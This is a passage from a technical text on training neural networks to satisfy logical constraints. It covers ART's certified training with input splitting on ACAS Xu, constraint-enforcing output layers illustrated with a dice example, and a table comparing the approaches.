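For a formula with several comparisons, one can bound the loss of each comparison and then apply the logic's connectives to the bounds. This is valid if raising the loss of a part never lowers the loss of the whole, as in DL2 and quantitative linear logic. It does not work for the Varnai–Dimarogonas conjunction, which is not monotone. In the running example, if each score varies by up to 0.2, the shortfalls are at most 1.4 and 0.9, so the DL2 loss is at most 2.3 anywhere in the region.

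Disjunctions are harder to bound. The constraint "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 0" is always true, but if x ranges from −1 to 1, each comparison can fail by 1, so this method gives a DL2 bound of 1 × 1 = 1. Splitting the range at 0 reduces the bound to 0, because one of the comparisons then holds throughout each half.

Lin and colleagues' ART combines a bounded logical loss with splitting. Its loss for a comparison is the distance from the network's output to the nearest output that satisfies it. "And" takes the maximum and "or" takes the minimum. Each training iteration does the following:

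1. Bound the loss over every box in the current division of the input region.
2. Update the weights to reduce the sum of these bounds plus the prediction loss.
3. Split the boxes with the largest bounds in half, along the input that seems to contribute most to the bound.

Training stops when the sum of the bounds is 0 and the prediction loss is low enough. In the car example, splitting each input's range in half once gives four boxes and lowers the largest bound on the violation from 11.875 to 9.125 before any weights change. The sum reached 0 after 11 iterations, with 76 boxes.

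Lin and colleagues prove that a bound of 0 implies the property. Strict inequalities are an exception, because a tie between "report" and "ignore" also has distance 0. Adding a small margin would fix this.

ART was tested on ACAS Xu, using tighter bounds than plain intervals give. The original training data was not available, so inputs were sampled and labelled with the original networks' outputs. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with those networks.

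| Original networks | Splitting | Proved safe | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 that violated a property | Yes | 100% | 96.10% |
| 36 that violated a property | No | 94.44% | 94.45% |
| 9 that were already safe | Yes | 100% | 96.25% |
| 9 that were already safe | No | 88.89% | 94.29% |

Splitting improved both safety and accuracy, and raised the average training time only from 58 to 69 seconds per network. The second group gives the fairer measure of accuracy, because the labels from an unsafe network may violate the specification. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021), which proposes a rival method, also reports that ART made all 45 networks safe, but it reports an accuracy loss of nearly 6 percentage points instead of about 4.

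Lin and colleagues also trained eight of the networks with the same distances evaluated at individual points, using either 5,000 points sampled from the properties or counterexamples from a verifier. Both versions failed to enforce the properties in most cases. Since the logic stayed the same, this is evidence for bounding the loss, but they did not test a PGD search during training.

ART did less well at predicting collisions between two vehicles. The network it trained provably satisfied 481 of 500 local properties, compared with 328 for the original network, but accuracy fell from 99.87% to 96.83%.

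Splitting also limits the approach to networks with few inputs. Halving every input once gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for an image with 784 pixels. The approach suits controllers better, and *Trainify* uses a related method for reinforcement learning. It trains on a coarse division of the states, then uses counterexamples to refine that division.

### Layers that rule out violations

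A constraint-enforcing layer converts a network's raw outputs into outputs that satisfy a given constraint. In their paper on quantitative linear logic, Flinkow and colleagues list several designs, including CCN+, the Semantic Probabilistic Layer and the Disjunctive Refinement Layer.

The Semantic Probabilistic Layer assigns probability 0 to every forbidden combination of labels and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose a network looks at a die and gives "face 1 is visible" a probability of 0.8 and "face 6 is visible" a probability of 0.6. The faces are opposite each other, so the constraint requires exactly one of them. Treating the two probabilities as independent gives:

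| Visible faces | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.48 | 0 |
| Only 1 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Only 6 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0 |

The layer changes the most likely combination from an impossible one to "only 1". It works the same way at every input, so the constraint holds throughout every region without a search. By comparison, training with quantitative linear logic gave a verified rate of only 14.7% for a similar constraint on the raw scores.

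If the true labels always obey the constraint, rescaling also never lowers the probability of the correct combination, because it divides by a number no larger than 1. The main difficulty is the number of combinations. Six faces have only 64, but 100 labels have too many to list, so practical layers need a more compact representation of the constraint.

The layer does not make the network robust. If a small perturbation changes the raw probabilities of faces 1 and 6 from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.8, the answer changes from 1 to 6. Both answers satisfy the constraint, but at least one is wrong. Robustness concerns the correct label or the output at a neighbouring input, and the layer does not have access to either.

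A layer can take the current input into account, however, so it can enforce a global property such as φ₂. When the intruder is distant and slow and "clear of conflict" has the highest score, the layer would swap that score with the second highest, so φ₂ would hold everywhere. But ACAS Xu follows the advisory with the lowest score, which the swap leaves unchanged, so the layer would satisfy the specification without changing the advice the aircraft receives.

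Another option for ACAS Xu is to keep part of the original lookup table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies such a hybrid, which combines a neural network's compactness with a table's provable correctness. In an earlier version, the network used more memory than the table.

### How the approaches compare and combine

| | Logical loss with a search | Certified training | Constraint-enforcing layer |
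|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | Any postcondition the logic can translate | Mostly robustness; in ART, combinations of linear comparisons over boxes | Relations among the outputs at one input, possibly with conditions on that input |
| Guarantee | None without a verifier | A proof if a sound bound shows no violation; otherwise none without a verifier | The constraint holds at every input |
| Main cost | Many search steps per update | Two forward passes for intervals, more for tighter bounds or splitting | Extra computation at every prediction |
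| Accuracy | Varies widely with the logic and constraint | Often much lower on images; 4 to 6 points lower on ACAS Xu | Little or no loss if the labels obey the constraint |

A layer that enforces the constraint is the obvious choice for a simple relation among outputs, because training can only make violations rarer. ART's results for global properties of a small controller are stronger than any achieved by combining a logical loss with a search. That combination is most useful for properties that a layer cannot enforce and that current bounds handle badly.

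The approaches can also be combined. MTL-IBP, for instance, could use a logical loss in place of cross-entropy, computing one term with PGD and the other with interval bounds. Flinkow and colleagues note that their losses can be used with any architecture, including one with a constraint-enforcing layer.

In the dice example, such a layer would guarantee exactly one face from each opposite pair, so training would only have to make the correct face the more probable of the two. The layer ranks face 1 above face 6 exactly when the raw probability of face 1 is higher. Robustness for all three pairs therefore reduces to three comparisons of raw probabilities. A logical loss can target these comparisons, intervals can bound them, and a verifier can check them without modelling the layer.
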